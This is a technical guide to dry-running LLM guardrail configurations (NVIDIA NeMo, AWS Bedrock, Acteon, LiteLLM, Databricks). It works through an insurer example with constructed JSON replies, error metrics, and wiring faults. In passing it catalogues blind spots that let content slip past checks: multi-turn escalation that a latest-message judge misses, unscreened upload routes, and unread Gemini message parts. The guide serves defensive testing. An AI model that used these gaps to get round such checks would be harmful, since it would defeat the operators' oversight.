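# Validating guardrail configurations before deployment: dry runs and judge errors

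## What a guardrail does and what a check of it must establish

A guardrail is a set of checks on what users send to a language model, what the model writes back, or both. The checks can block or change a message. Cloud vendors sell guardrails as a configurable product. The Amazon Web Services page *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a bank that blocks requests for illegal investment advice and a call centre that removes personal details from its call summaries. The operator, meaning the company that runs the assistant, picks the checks, writes some of the policies in ordinary English and decides what happens when a check flags a message. These choices make up the guardrail configuration.

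Operators commonly misconfigure guardrails by mistyping a pattern, attaching a check to the wrong side of the conversation, or forgetting to switch it on. A dry run, which sends one message through the checks and reports the decision without carrying it out, is good at exposing these mistakes. But many checks are language models that interpret a written policy, and a model can answer in the right format and state high confidence while being wrong about the message. Whether a test catches that error depends on what the tester already knows about the message.

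### From message to verdict

Input checks run on the user's message before it reaches the model, and output checks run on the model's reply before it reaches the user. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which documents the company's NeMo Guardrails library, describes these two as the most common. It also lists checks on the documents a system retrieves, the course of a conversation over several turns, and calls to outside tools.

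On either side, the software must first extract the text to check, and it may extract less than an operator expects. According to *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, by the data company Databricks, the gateway sends only the text of the last user message to an input check and only the assistant's reply to an output check. Neither check receives the operator's standing instructions to the model, earlier turns, tool calls or images. If a user works up to a forbidden request over six mild messages, the input check therefore receives each message separately, and Databricks lists such gradual escalation among the things its guardrails cannot detect.

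The checks then run, usually in parallel to save time, and the software combines their results. In Databricks, the gateway blocks a message as soon as any blocking check flags it. The model behind the check also returns a confidence score between 0 and 1, but the score doesn't affect the outcome, so even a low-confidence flag blocks the message.

A guardrail returns a verdict, the final decision to pass, block or modify the message. NVIDIA's *Checking Messages Against Rails* calls these PASSED, BLOCKED and MODIFIED. Modifying usually means replacing something sensitive, such as an email address, with a placeholder. On Databricks, the modifying check runs only after every blocking check has passed the message. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, if an input check intervenes, the user gets a canned message and AWS discards the model's work on the request. If an output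 check intervenes, the canned message replaces the reply the model has already written, or the software masks the offending part and sends the rest.

### Rules and judges

Some checks are deterministic rules, such as a pattern match or a word list. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* sets up a rule that looks for the format of an American social security number (three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits) and for a few words such as "password" and "secret". The rule uses no language model. The same text always gives the same result, which anyone who can read the pattern can work out by hand. The rule's failures are predictable too. Red Hat shows it blocking a user who writes "Here is my password for the system", which seems reasonable, but it would also block a user who writes that she has forgotten her password and needs help.

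Other checks are judges, which are language models or trained classifiers that read the message and return a label. Red Hat's judge receives a ten-line written policy (one line forbids abusive language, "even if just a few words"), followed by the message and a yes-or-no question about whether to block it. Databricks asks its judges for a structured record with a true-or-false flag and a confidence score. A judge may be a general-purpose model working from such a prompt or a guard model trained specifically to label content as safe or unsafe.

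Judges are useful because they can consider context. Databricks claims that its judges can tell a real violation from news reporting, fiction or teaching material, which no list of words can do. But nobody can work out from the policy how a judge will label a particular message, so one has to run the judge to find out.

Products mix the two kinds, sometimes within a single filter. In AWS's guardrails, the word filter matches exact strings, the content filter classifies, and the sensitive information filter does both: it detects things like dates of birth probabilistically and also matches patterns that the operator writes. The distinction matters because an operator can generalize fairly well from one successful test of a rule to similar messages, but not from one successful test of a judge. A judge can also change after the test. AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters and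 recommends that customers keep testing for that reason.

### An insurance company's assistant

Suppose an insurer runs an assistant for questions about claims and cover, and puts two input checks in front of it, a rule and a judge. The rule flags any message that contains sixteen digits in a row, the usual length of a payment card number. The judge's short policy is to flag messages that insult, threaten or demean anyone, but not complaints, however angry. The software blocks the message if either check flags it.

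A member of staff has read ten incoming messages and recorded that four break the insurer's policy and six don't. The messages and her decisions form a very small labelled set. The table compares her decisions with the guardrail's.

| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail passes |
|---|---|---|
| Message violates the policy (4) | 3 true positives: a card number and two plain insults | 1 false negative: an insult in the form of a compliment |
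| Message is permitted (6) | 2 false positives: a sixteen-digit claim reference, and a customer who quotes what the other driver shouted at her | 4 true negatives: questions about a windscreen, a new address, cover abroad and a late payment |

A false positive is a permitted message that the guardrail flags. A false negative, or miss, is a violating message that it lets pass. Three rates follow from the four cells, and they have different denominators, which is where people tend to get confused:

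- Recall is the share of violating messages that the guardrail catches: 3 of 4, or 75%. The remaining 25% is the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of permitted messages that it wrongly flags: 2 of 6, or 33%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct: 3 of 5, or 60%.

These figures describe the whole pipeline and are a poor guide to the judge's performance. Three of the ten messages are abusive, and the judge catches two of them, so its recall on abuse is 67%. The pipeline's recall is higher because the rule caught the card number. The false positives also come from both checks, since the rule matched a claim reference, as its pattern requires, and the judge mislabelled a quotation. When a pipeline blocks a message if either check flags it, one false flag is enough to block a customer's legitimate message. Adding another check can add both correct and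 incorrect blocks, but it cannot remove any.

The two kinds of error harm people in different ways. A false negative exposes somebody to content that the policy was meant to keep out. A false positive can stop a woman who has just had a car accident from reporting it, and it also makes work for the operator. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models for a particular locale, measures false positives because its developers had found in live use that they raised maintenance costs and made the product worse for users. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a pattern-based guardrail's precision (0.733) and recall (0.688) separately because wasted reviewer effort and an uncaught violation are not interchangeable.

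Many published results combine the two kinds of error into one number, usually the F1-score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This can hide large differences between models. *TRACE* (2026) is a benchmark that ran 18 guard models on the prompts, reasoning and final answers of language models. On final answers, two generations of Meta's guard model, LlamaGuard-2 and LlamaGuard-4, have nearly the same F1-score (63.4% and 62.9%), but LlamaGuard-2 errs mainly by flagging safe content and LlamaGuard-4 by passing unsafe content. One model might therefore be a reasonable choice for the insurer even though the other would be the wrong one.

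Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is an even worse measure. Accuracy in the example is 70%, but if only one message in a hundred is a violation, a guardrail that never blocks anything scores 99%. Google advises developers to avoid accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other.

Precision can mislead in a similar way, because it depends on how common violations are. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better-balanced models in *TRACE*, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Suppose it kept those rates on 10,000 messages, of which 100 were violations. It would catch about 90 violations but also flag about 900 of the 9,900 permitted messages, so about ten in every eleven flags would be mistakes. There is no particular reason to assume that the same rates would hold for an insurer's customers.

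### Three questions for a check

Before the insurer turns its guardrail on, a check of the configuration has to answer three questions.

A check must establish that the configuration is wired as intended. The rule should run on customers' messages, the judge should receive the message text and the right policy, and a flag from either should block the message. The operator designed the configuration, so she knows what should happen. If she sends a message with sixteen digits in a row and it passes, she can tell there is a fault without deciding whether the message is acceptable.

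A check must also establish whether the guardrail behaves sensibly when a part fails. The judge usually runs on another machine, and a call to it can time out or return an error or gibberish. The guardrail then has to fail closed, which means blocking the message, or fail open, which means letting it pass. Databricks' guardrails fail closed. The gateway makes up to two attempts of 15 seconds each and blocks the request if it gets no answer it can parse. In log mode, which records results on live traffic without enforcing them, the same guardrail silently lets the message through. One of NVIDIA's two engines returns BLOCKED for both refusals and internal errors, but with a different message for errors, so that an application doesn't tell a customer that her question was improper when a server was down. For the insurer, failing closed means that an outage at the judge shuts the assistant for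 everybody, and failing open means that abuse gets through until somebody notices. Either might be sensible. The insurer can choose one in advance, then break the connection on purpose to test whether the guardrail behaves as intended.

Are the judge's labels right? This is a question about the messages, and the operator's design doesn't contain the answer.

The missing piece is what software testers call an oracle, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) counts the oracle as one of the four parts of any test, along with the input, the program and the output, and calls it the difficult one. For wiring, the oracle is the operator's own design. Some failures can be recognised without consulting the design, since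 a crash is an obvious fault whatever the program was for. For the judge's labels, the oracle would have to be the truth about each message, such as whether a customer is in fact insulting somebody.

The software holds the text of the message, the policy, and the judge's label, but not the correct label. If it did, the insurer could use that label directly and would not need the judge. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) states that for many systems, the only way to find out whether an output is right is to redo the system's work, by hand or by some other laborious interpretation. A judge's work is to read a message against a policy, so somebody has to do that reading to check the label. Barr and colleagues likewise treat a human as the final source when no specification or automatic method is adequate.

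The configuration includes a written policy, but the policy is a general standard and does not settle how it applies to every message. "Insults, threatens or demeans anyone" leaves open whether a quoted insult counts. The insurer is still better off with its policy than with a bare instruction to block anything bad. Mughal and Bilal distinguish a verdict that rests on a written description of what is wanted from one that rests only on what a model absorbed in training, and they argue that people can point to the written description when they defend the verdict. They also warn that the phrase "LLM as a judge" describes how somebody arrives at a verdict and gives no reason to trust that verdict.

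A sample in NVIDIA's *Running Checks with Guardrails* shows that the overall status can look right even when the results of the individual checks do not. The configuration has one judge for the user's message and another for the assistant's reply. In the test conversation, the user asks how to collect a life insurance policy, and the assistant replies, "You are stupid." The overall status is blocked, which looks right given the insult, but the input judge blocked the insurance question and the output judge passed the insult. The pass may be defensible, since the policy for replies covers explicit and harmful content and requires polite refusals but doesn't mention abuse as such. It is hard to find any line in the policy for users that the insurance question breaks. NVIDIA prints the result without comment, and it may be an illustration rather than a recorded run. Either way, both judges returned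 valid labels and the software combined them correctly, so a reader can spot the mistake only by understanding the two messages.

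## Sending one input through the pipeline without acting on the result

NVIDIA's sample comes from its checks endpoint, an address where a program sends a request and receives a reply. The endpoint takes a conversation and a guardrail configuration, runs the configuration's input and output checks on the conversation, and returns the verdict. The assistant's own model doesn't write anything. NVIDIA suggests using the endpoint to test a configuration before deployment, screen live messages, and audit replies that a model wrote earlier. The call is the same in each case, and it counts as a dry run only when nobody acts on the verdict.

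### What goes into a request

A request to the checks endpoint must contain a model name and a list of messages. Each message has a role, such as user or assistant, and the tester writes both sides of the conversation. To test whether the guardrail stops an assistant from insulting a customer, she can write an insult and label it as the assistant's, rather than chat with the finished assistant until it produces one.

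The tester also chooses the configuration. She can name one she has stored or write a full configuration, including its prompts, into the request, which lets her try it before saving it. If she does neither, the endpoint uses a configuration called system/default, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail check request*, the formal description of the endpoint. A tester who forgets to specify a configuration may therefore get a reassuring result from one she has never read. The reply can include the names of the configurations it used, which are worth checking.

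The model name determines which model NVIDIA's general-purpose "self-check" judges use to read the message. The endpoint doesn't use that model to answer the user. Guard models for content safety and topic control are set in the configuration instead. If the insurer tests its self-check judge with one model name and goes live with another, it will deploy a judge it hasn't tested. The name makes no difference for a configuration made only of rules, and Red Hat fills in "test".

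### What comes back

The reply contains an overall status and a status for each rail, NVIDIA's word for a check. NVIDIA's guide lists two statuses, "success" and "blocked". The formal description adds a third, "unknown", without explaining when it occurs. A script should test for "success" explicitly, because one that passes everything except "blocked" would also pass "unknown". NVIDIA's library has a verdict for modified messages, but the reply has no matching status, so the status alone can't confirm that a check masked an email address.

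In Red Hat's samples, the reply to a message that passes lists every rail, but the reply to a blocked message lists only the rail that blocked it. A rail missing from a blocked reply may therefore have passed the message or never run. Red Hat's configuration puts a detector for personal details before a pattern rule. When the pattern rule blocks a message about a password, the reply omits the detector, which presumably ran and passed the message. When the detector blocks an email address, the reply omits the pattern rule, perhaps because it never ran.

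The tester has to request logs to see anything beyond the verdict. These can include the rails that ran, their decisions, and every call to a judge, with its duration, the full prompt and the judge's answer. I would prioritize the prompt because it is the exact text the judge received.

NVIDIA's *Logging and Debugging Guardrails Generated Responses* explains how to investigate a message that a guardrail blocks unexpectedly. The developer finds the input rail whose "stop" field is true, then prints the prompt and answer for each judge call that rail made.

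A judge's answer is usually short. In a sample from NVIDIA's *Checking a Guardrail*, an older page on the same endpoint, two judges together read 324 tokens (word fragments) and wrote six, taking 0.64 of the check's 0.68 seconds. A yes or a no takes up most of those six tokens, so the log shows what each judge decided but not why. In the logging guide's sample of a full run, the assistant also replies, and the run took 2.85 seconds and five model calls. The two self-check judges took 0.87 seconds of that, and most of the rest went on working out and writing the reply, which a dry run leaves out.

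### Three messages to the insurer's assistant

Suppose the insurer builds its two input checks in NeMo Guardrails and stores them as "default/claims-assistant". The rule runs first, then the judge, and the software stops at the first check that blocks the input. The request and replies below are made-up examples that use the field names in NVIDIA's documentation and leave out irrelevant fields.

```json
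{
  "model": "default/judge-model",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "user",
     "content": "My card number is 4111111111111111. Can I pay with it?"}
  ],
  "guardrails": {
    "config_id": "default/claims-assistant",
    "options": {"log": {"llm_calls": true}}
  }
}
```

The card number is a well-known dummy for testing payments. A real customer's number would be a bad choice because the request may end up in a log or on the judge provider's servers.

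Constructed reply to the card number:

```json
{
  "status": "blocked",
  "rails_status": {
    "regex check input": {"status": "blocked"}
  },
  "guardrails_data": {
    "config_ids": ["default/claims-assistant"],
    "log": {"llm_calls": []}
  }
}
```

The "status" field holds the verdict. The entry under "rails_status" shows that the verdict came from the rule ("regex" is short for regular expression, a notation for text patterns), and "config_ids" confirms that the endpoint used the insurer's own configuration. The empty "llm_calls" list means that no judge read the message, so this test supports the rule but provides no evidence about the judge, which might not even be connected.

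For the second test, she keeps the request and changes the message to "Your claims handler is a useless idiot." Constructed reply:

```json
{
  "status": "blocked",
  "rails_status": {
    "self check input": {"status": "blocked"}
  },
  "guardrails_data": {
    "config_ids": ["default/claims-assistant"],
    "log": {"llm_calls": [{
      "task": "self_check_input",
      "prompt": "Policy: block messages that insult, threaten or demean anyone, but not complaints, however angry. Message: 'Your claims handler is a useless idiot.' Should the message be blocked (Yes or No)?",
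      "completion": "Yes",
      "duration": 0.34
    }]}
  }
}
```

This time the judge blocked the message. The "prompt" field contains both the current policy and the customer's whole message, so the pipeline works up to the judge. If the message were missing, or the policy were last month's, the tester would see it in this field, even though the status might look normal. The "completion" field holds the judge's answer, and "duration" is in seconds.

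The third message is an ordinary question, "Does my policy cover a cracked windscreen?" Constructed reply:

```json
{
  "status": "success",
  "rails_status": {
    "regex check input": {"status": "success"},
    "self check input": {"status": "success"}
  },
  "guardrails_data": {
    "config_ids": ["default/claims-assistant"],
    "log": {"llm_calls": [{
      "task": "self_check_input",
      "prompt": "Policy: block messages that insult, threaten or demean anyone, but not complaints, however angry. Message: 'Does my policy cover a cracked windscreen?' Should the message be blocked (Yes or No)?",
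      "completion": "No",
      "duration": 0.31
    }]}
  }
}
```

"No" means the message is allowed, because the prompt asks whether to block it. "Success" means only that no check blocked the message. A configuration with no working checks could also return "success", so the tester should look for both rail names in the reply and never test with only harmless messages.

She can tell that the judge was right about the windscreen only because she picked a message that nobody could mistake for an insult.

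### Amazon's two calls

Amazon's ApplyGuardrail checks text against a guardrail that the operator has already saved. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), the request contains the guardrail's identifier and version, the text, and a "source" field that marks the text as input or output. The version is either a number or DRAFT, the working copy that the operator is still editing. As with NVIDIA's endpoint, no model writes a reply, and an application can use the same call on live traffic.

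The main field in the reply is "action", which is either NONE or GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED. The second value covers both blocking and masking, so the tester reads "outputs" to tell them apart. That field contains the operator's canned refusal if the message was blocked, or the original text with a placeholder such as {NAME} if it was masked. It is an empty list if the message was untouched. If the insurer means to block card numbers but has set the check to mask them, an automated test that looks only for GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED would still pass.

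Below the action, the reply lists the results by policy: denied topics, content filters, word lists and personal details. By default it includes only what the guardrail detected. The tester can request the full output, which adds entries for filters that found nothing and can show, for example, that the insults filter ran and rated a message LOW. The full output doesn't add these entries for word lists or for patterns that the operator wrote. If the insurer's sixteen-digit pattern is absent from the reply, the pattern may have failed to match or somebody may have deleted it, and the tester needs to send a message that should match to find out. According to AWS's reference page for the call, *ApplyGuardrail*, the reply also includes the version that the service applied and two character counts, "guarded" and "total". A gap between the counts suggests that some of the text went unchecked.

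In June 2026 Amazon added a second call, InvokeGuardrailChecks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) presents it as a tool for agents, meaning assistants that work through many steps and use other software. The call needs no saved guardrail. AWS's *Concepts* explains that a check runs only if its field is present in the request. The available checks cover five categories of harmful content, three kinds of attack on the assistant's instructions, and 31 types of personal detail. They don't include the operator's own denied topics, word lists or patterns, so the insurer couldn't use this call to test its card rule, although it could try Amazon's built-in card detector.

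The larger difference is that InvokeGuardrailChecks returns scores between 0 and 1 and takes no action. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes it as "detect-only", so the operator's own code compares the scores with a threshold and acts. For personal details, the score is the model's confidence that the detail is there. For harmful content and attacks, AWS's *Score definitions* calls it a severity score, which measures how strongly the text matches the category, and says explicitly that it does not measure the model's confidence. A severity of 0.4 for insults therefore doesn't mean a 40% chance that the message is an insult.

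Severity takes only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If the insurer blocks at or above its threshold, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 have the same effect, so a dry run that shows no change between them doesn't indicate a fault.

The insurer's three messages would produce results like these, which are again constructed and follow the format of AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*. The first yields an entry of type CREDIT_DEBIT_CARD_NUMBER with a confidence of 0.8, a "beginOffset" of 18 and an "endOffset" of 34, which mark where the sixteen digits start and end. The "idiot" message gets a severity of 0.8 for INSULTS. The windscreen question gets 0 for INSULTS and an empty list of personal details. None of these replies includes a decision to block or allow the message, because the insurer's own code makes that decision. The dry run therefore tests Amazon's detectors but not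 the insurer's code. If that code had a reversed comparison sign, it would let every serious insult through and block the windscreen question, but the dry run's replies would be the same.

### Acteon and LiteLLM

Acteon is a gateway that applies rules to automated actions, such as sending an email, before carrying them out. To do a dry run, the operator adds "dry_run=true" to the URL of an otherwise normal request. According to Acteon's *Dry-Run Mode*, the gateway then evaluates all the rules and calls the model judge if one is configured. It doesn't carry out the action, take the lock that normally stops two machines from handling the same action at once, save any state, write an audit record or update the rate-limit counters.

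The dry-run switch is meant to leave no trace, which limits what it can test. Acteon's rules for dropping duplicates rely on a key stored for each action, but a dry run stores no key. If a tester sends the same email twice in dry-run mode, the second won't count as a duplicate. Any rule that depends on earlier traffic has this problem.

The reply has three fields: the verdict, the rule that matched, and the service that would have handled the action. The verdict is one of eleven, including allow, deny, reroute and request approval. An "allow" with no matched rule is worth checking, because it can mean that no rule applied. Acteon's *Rule Playground* documents a separate rule-testing call that marks this case with a "default fallthrough" entry in its list of results.

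According to Acteon's *LLM Guardrails*, the judge returns a decision, an explanation and a confidence score, but none of the three fields in the dry-run reply is for the explanation or the score. A tester who disagrees with a verdict therefore has less information to work with than she would with NVIDIA's logs. A dry run skips the action but still calls the judge, so the text goes to whichever company runs the model, and the operator pays for the call.

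LiteLLM is a gateway between applications and many companies' models. LiteLLM's *Guardrail Testing Playground* describes a page where an administrator can select several guardrails, type one message and see whether each guardrail passed or blocked it. This is a quick way to compare guardrails from different suppliers, including Amazon, on an awkward message, such as one where a customer quotes what the other driver shouted at her. The documentation doesn't mention a combined verdict or what the gateway records about the test.

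| Call | Configuration tested | What it runs | What it skips | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's checks endpoint | Stored, or written into the request | Input and output rails, including judges | The assistant's reply | Overall status, status by rail, optional logs with judge prompts and answers |
| Amazon's ApplyGuardrail | Saved draft or numbered version | The guardrail's policies, on text marked as input or output | The assistant's reply | Action, replacement text, findings by policy |
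| Amazon's InvokeGuardrailChecks | Checks listed in the request | Only those checks | The assistant's reply, and any decision to block or mask | Scores from 0 to 1 |
| Acteon's dry-run mode | The gateway's current rules | All rules and the judge | The action, locks, saved state, audit records, rate counters | Verdict, matched rule, intended service |
| LiteLLM's test page | Guardrails that the tester ticks | Each guardrail on the same text | Not documented | Passed or blocked, by guardrail |

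Acteon documents which records a test leaves untouched. NVIDIA and Amazon don't do this for their calls, which makes sense because those calls also serve live traffic. An operator who counts blocks from her logs should therefore check whether the count includes her own tests. AWS also rejects calls to ApplyGuardrail once an account exceeds its quota, so a large batch of tests from the production account could cause AWS to reject calls that check customers' messages.

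### The same practice in other rule systems

Dry runs are common in software unrelated to language models. Engineers who manage access rights or network traffic work with long lists of interacting rules, and a mistake can lock out a whole company, so they like to check what a rule would do before enforcing it. Cloudflare's *Rules Trace* documents one such tool for Cloudflare's network, which sits in front of other companies' websites. The tool lists the steps that act on a web request, with each rule's matching expression, its action and whether it matched.

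ezrules, a rules engine for screening transactions, has a closer equivalent to Acteon's switch. Its *Evaluator API* has one address for live decisions and another for tests. The test address accepts the same fields, converts them the same way and applies the same rules, but doesn't save the event or the decision. In the sample, a payment of 15,000 triggers a rule called HIGH_AMOUNT and gets the outcome HOLD. The reply also includes a second rule that ran but didn't match, and its record identifiers are empty because nothing was saved.

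A dry run comes close to a complete test of a rule like HIGH_AMOUNT, because the correct result follows from the configuration. Guardrail products also let users send one request and get one verdict without acting on it, but a judge produces that verdict, so the configuration alone no longer determines the correct answer.

### Before saving, after saving and in a build pipeline

NVIDIA's endpoint is the best of the five for trying a configuration before saving it, because the request can include the whole configuration. The insurer can reword one line of its abuse policy, resend the insult and the windscreen question, and discard the new wording if either result is wrong. InvokeGuardrailChecks also works without saving anything, but only for Amazon's built-in detectors. With ApplyGuardrail, the nearest equivalent is to save the change to the working draft and test DRAFT. AWS's *Test your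 guardrail* describes a window in Amazon's web console for the same purpose. That window calls a model and shows its reply, so it is better for seeing what a customer would see than for isolating a check.

A successful test of an inline configuration doesn't show that the stored one is correct, because somebody may have pasted an old copy or saved the right one under the wrong name. After saving, the insurer should send the same messages again, referring to the configuration by its stored name. Amazon's numbered versions make this simpler. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes a version as a snapshot of the draft, and an application doesn't use a new version until the operator points it there. The insurer can create version 4, test it by number while customers are still on version 3, and then switch. It should not test DRAFT instead, because a colleague may have edited the draft since the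 snapshot.

A build pipeline is a series of automatic steps that runs whenever somebody changes a piece of software and stops the change if a step fails. A dry run works well as one of these steps. The insurer keeps its three messages and their expected verdicts in a file, sends each message, and compares the actual verdict with the expected one. LiteLLM's page is the wrong tool here because a person has to click through it. NVIDIA's endpoint and ApplyGuardrail both work, and Acteon accepts a batch of actions in a single dry run. The comparison should cover more than the overall status. For the card number, the test should also require that the rule did the blocking, because a judge that also blocks card numbers could hide a broken pattern. *Rule Playground* documents a small tool in which Google's Gemini model evaluates code or scenarios against written rules, and it is unrelated to Acteon's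 page of the same title. It describes the same practice, in which rule authors attach test cases to a rule and run them in the pipeline to catch unintended changes.

Judges make such tests slower and less predictable, so Acteon supplies several stand-ins. One always allows the action, one simulates a failing judge, and one captures every call so that a test can inspect it. With the first, the insurer can test its rules in a fraction of a second and at no cost, but a pass doesn't show how the real judge would behave. The third can confirm that the judge would get the right text. It makes sense to run tests with the stand-ins on every change and to run a smaller set of messages through the real judge before each release.

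The insurer also needs to run the real judge on a schedule, because a supplier's automatic update can change the judge while the insurer's saved settings stay the same. A pipeline that starts only when the insurer edits its own files would miss that change.

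## Rule and wiring errors that a dry run finds or misses

The insurer's build pipeline now sends three messages, each with an obvious correct outcome. Such messages show whether a check runs, but they rarely expose errors in a rule's pattern, because a faulty pattern usually handles obvious cases correctly.

### Four inputs for each rule

A tester learns more from four inputs for each rule:

- a message that the rule must block
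- a message that it must pass, preferably one that resembles a violation
- a message near the boundary of the rule, such as a violation in an unusual format
- a malformed message, such as one with no text

She should write down the right verdict for each before running anything, because it is easy to invent a reason for a surprising result afterward. She should base the verdicts on what the insurer wants, because verdicts based on the pattern would only confirm that the software can match patterns.

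Suppliers' examples tend to test only easy cases. Databricks' *Tutorial* attaches three policies to a model, sends one prompt to trigger each, then sends an ordinary prompt that should pass. The example in LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* tests a series of guardrails with "What is 2+2?" and a message containing a social security number, and reports pass, fail or error for each step.

The insurer's card rule matches sixteen digits in a row (`\d{16}`). It gets two of the four inputs wrong.

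| Input | Message | Right verdict | Rule's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must be blocked | My card number is 4111111111111111. | Block | Block |
| Must pass | My policy number is 2026000000012345. | Pass | Block |
| Near the boundary | My card number is 4111 1111 1111 1111. | Block | Pass |
| Malformed | A user message with no text field | Whatever the insurer chose for errors | Depends on the software |

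Missing the spaced number is the worse mistake, because cards usually show their digits in groups of four and many customers will copy them that way. The pattern `\d([ -]?\d){15}` fixes this by allowing a space or hyphen before each digit after the first. It still misses American Express card numbers, which have fifteen digits. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a detector in the company's data protection software that looks for 14 to 19 digits, with or without formatting.

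A looser pattern would still match the policy number. The usual remedy is to add the Luhn check, an arithmetic test that valid card numbers pass. Starting from the right, the check doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. A number passes if the total is a multiple of ten. The dummy card number totals 30 and passes, while the policy number totals 35 and fails. Databricks combines a pattern with this check in its card detector.

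However, one number in ten passes the Luhn check by chance. Policy 2026000000012340, five places earlier in the insurer's sequence, also has a Luhn sum of 30, so the improved rule would still block a customer who quotes it. That number belongs in the test file too, so the insurer can decide whether to tolerate the error or exempt its own policy numbers.

Better card detectors can also make a working rule look broken in testing. Microsoft's detector ignores the numbers that banks reserve for testing, and another Microsoft page uses 4111111111111111 as its example of a number to exclude. If the insurer switched to a detector like this, its standard test message would get through even if the rule worked. The number of a cancelled company card would be a better test.

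Testing with malformed input shows what a rule does when data it expects is missing. Databricks lets operators write rules as short functions in SQL, a database language. According to Databricks' *Service policy function reference*, a comparison that reads a missing field raises an error, and the gateway then denies the request. This stops a rule from allowing a message just because a field is missing. But if a rule compares a project label on each request with a list, and one of the insurer's older applications never sends the label, the rule would block every request from that application. A tester whose requests all carry the label wouldn't notice.

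According to the same reference, a rule can pass its test and then fail when the operator attaches it to a service. The "Test function" button checks only whether the rule works as SQL. The live gateway translates the rule into another language that supports a small part of SQL and doesn't accept common constructs such as BETWEEN. Databricks checks for this when the operator attaches the rule.

### Checks that never run

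A guardrail that checks nothing gives the right verdict on every harmless message. There are several ways to build one by accident.

The check() function in NVIDIA's library selects which checks to run based on the roles of the messages. A user message triggers the input checks and an assistant message triggers the output checks. If the request contains neither, the function returns PASSED without running any checks. For example, a tester who sends a fetched document containing a card number as a lone "tool" message gets PASSED, whether or not the guardrail would catch the number. A test file that contains only user messages never runs the output checks. Testers can override the automatic selection by naming the checks they want in the optional rail_types setting.

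The security company NeuralTrust uses a "direction" field to select input or output rules. If the calling program omits the field or always sets it to input, the output rules never run, in tests or in live use.

An empty configuration passes everything. Future AGI's *Test a guardrail* warns that with nothing configured, "every prompt just passes through" its test panel. NeuralTrust's service returns "allow" with no findings when it can't match a request to a policy, which looks much like the result for a clean message.

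Testers can also misread the result. Future AGI's panel shows "OK" when a check matches but its action is only to warn or log. Databricks' guardrails, as documented in May 2026, refuse a message with the web error code 400. In the newer version, according to Databricks' *Service policies for AI securables*, a refusal in a chat returns code 200, which means success, with a short notice in place of the assistant's reply. A test script written for the older version would record every blocked message as allowed.

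A guardrail can also be valid and enabled but attached to nothing. AISIX, a gateway made by API7, stores a guardrail's definition separately from its attachments, which determine the traffic it covers. According to API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior*, a guardrail without attachments inspects no traffic. The gateway logs a single warning instead of treating this as an error, and the dashboard shows the label "Not attached". This can happen when an operator creates the guardrail through a script and forgets the separate call that attaches it, or deletes the only model it was attached to.

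A direct test won't show that the attachment is missing. API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* explains how to run an Amazon guardrail behind the AISIX gateway. If the insurer did that and forgot the attachment, ApplyGuardrail would still block the card number, because that call goes straight to Amazon. The whole build pipeline would pass while no customer's message went through the guardrail. The guide therefore ends with two test messages sent through the gateway. A question about the capital of France should get an answer, and a request containing a banned code name should get a refusal.

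Such a test should use the same model name as the live assistant. AISIX can put several models behind one group name, and a guardrail attached to one of those models doesn't run when the assistant calls the group name. A guardrail attached to openai/\*, which matches every model name beginning with openai/, covers openai/gpt-4o only until somebody creates a separate entry for that exact name. The guardrail itself hasn't been edited at that point, so tests that run only when its files change would miss the loss of coverage.

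The dry run should also use the same route as customers' traffic. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* says that AISIX never screens its file upload and download routes, whatever guardrails the operator has attached, and that its usage records don't show that the files went unscreened. Databricks' service policies don't run on an older text-completion interface, and the documentation says that a successful response there doesn't mean any policy evaluated it. If the insurer's customers can upload letters, testing the chat window doesn't show whether the letters are screened.

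A dry run can also mislead if it starts too soon after a change. According to Databricks' *Create and attach a service policy*, changes typically take a minute or two to reach the gateway. A tester who corrects a pattern and immediately resends her message may be testing the old version, and may then change the corrected pattern unnecessarily.

### What the judge receives

In the May 2026 version of Databricks' guardrails, the judge receives only the customer's latest message or the assistant's reply. For requests in Google's Gemini format, the gateway reads only the first part of the latest message, so text in a second part never reaches the judge.

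Suppose a customer sends the insurer's assistant these messages, one at a time:

1. Who is handling my claim?
2. Does she work at the Leeds office?
3. What time does that office close?
4. Good. I'll be waiting for her outside.

The messages together look like a threat, which the insurer's policy forbids, but the last one alone could come from someone picking up a friend. A judge that receives only the last message may well pass it, and that label would be defensible given the input. Rewording the policy or using a better model won't help, because the judge doesn't have the first three messages.

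The newer service policies address this for input checks. The form for creating a policy now sets a default window of the last ten turns, which the operator can change to another number or the whole conversation. But a policy with no window set still judges only the latest message, so two policies with identical wording can behave differently. Output checks still include only the reply, so the judge receives an answer like "Yes, you're covered for that" without the customer's question.

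The tester can check what the judge receives without deciding whether any label is right. She puts a nonsense word in an early turn, sends the whole conversation through the gateway, and searches for the word in the judge's logged prompt. On Databricks, she first has to turn on logging for the judge's own endpoint. She shouldn't paste the conversation into a single message, because the judge would then receive more than it does in live use.

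Other gateways select the text differently. LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a judge that labels the latest turn of a request and receives earlier messages only as context, so that an acceptable history doesn't hide an unacceptable new message. AISIX uses the whole request by default, but the operator can choose the latest turn instead.

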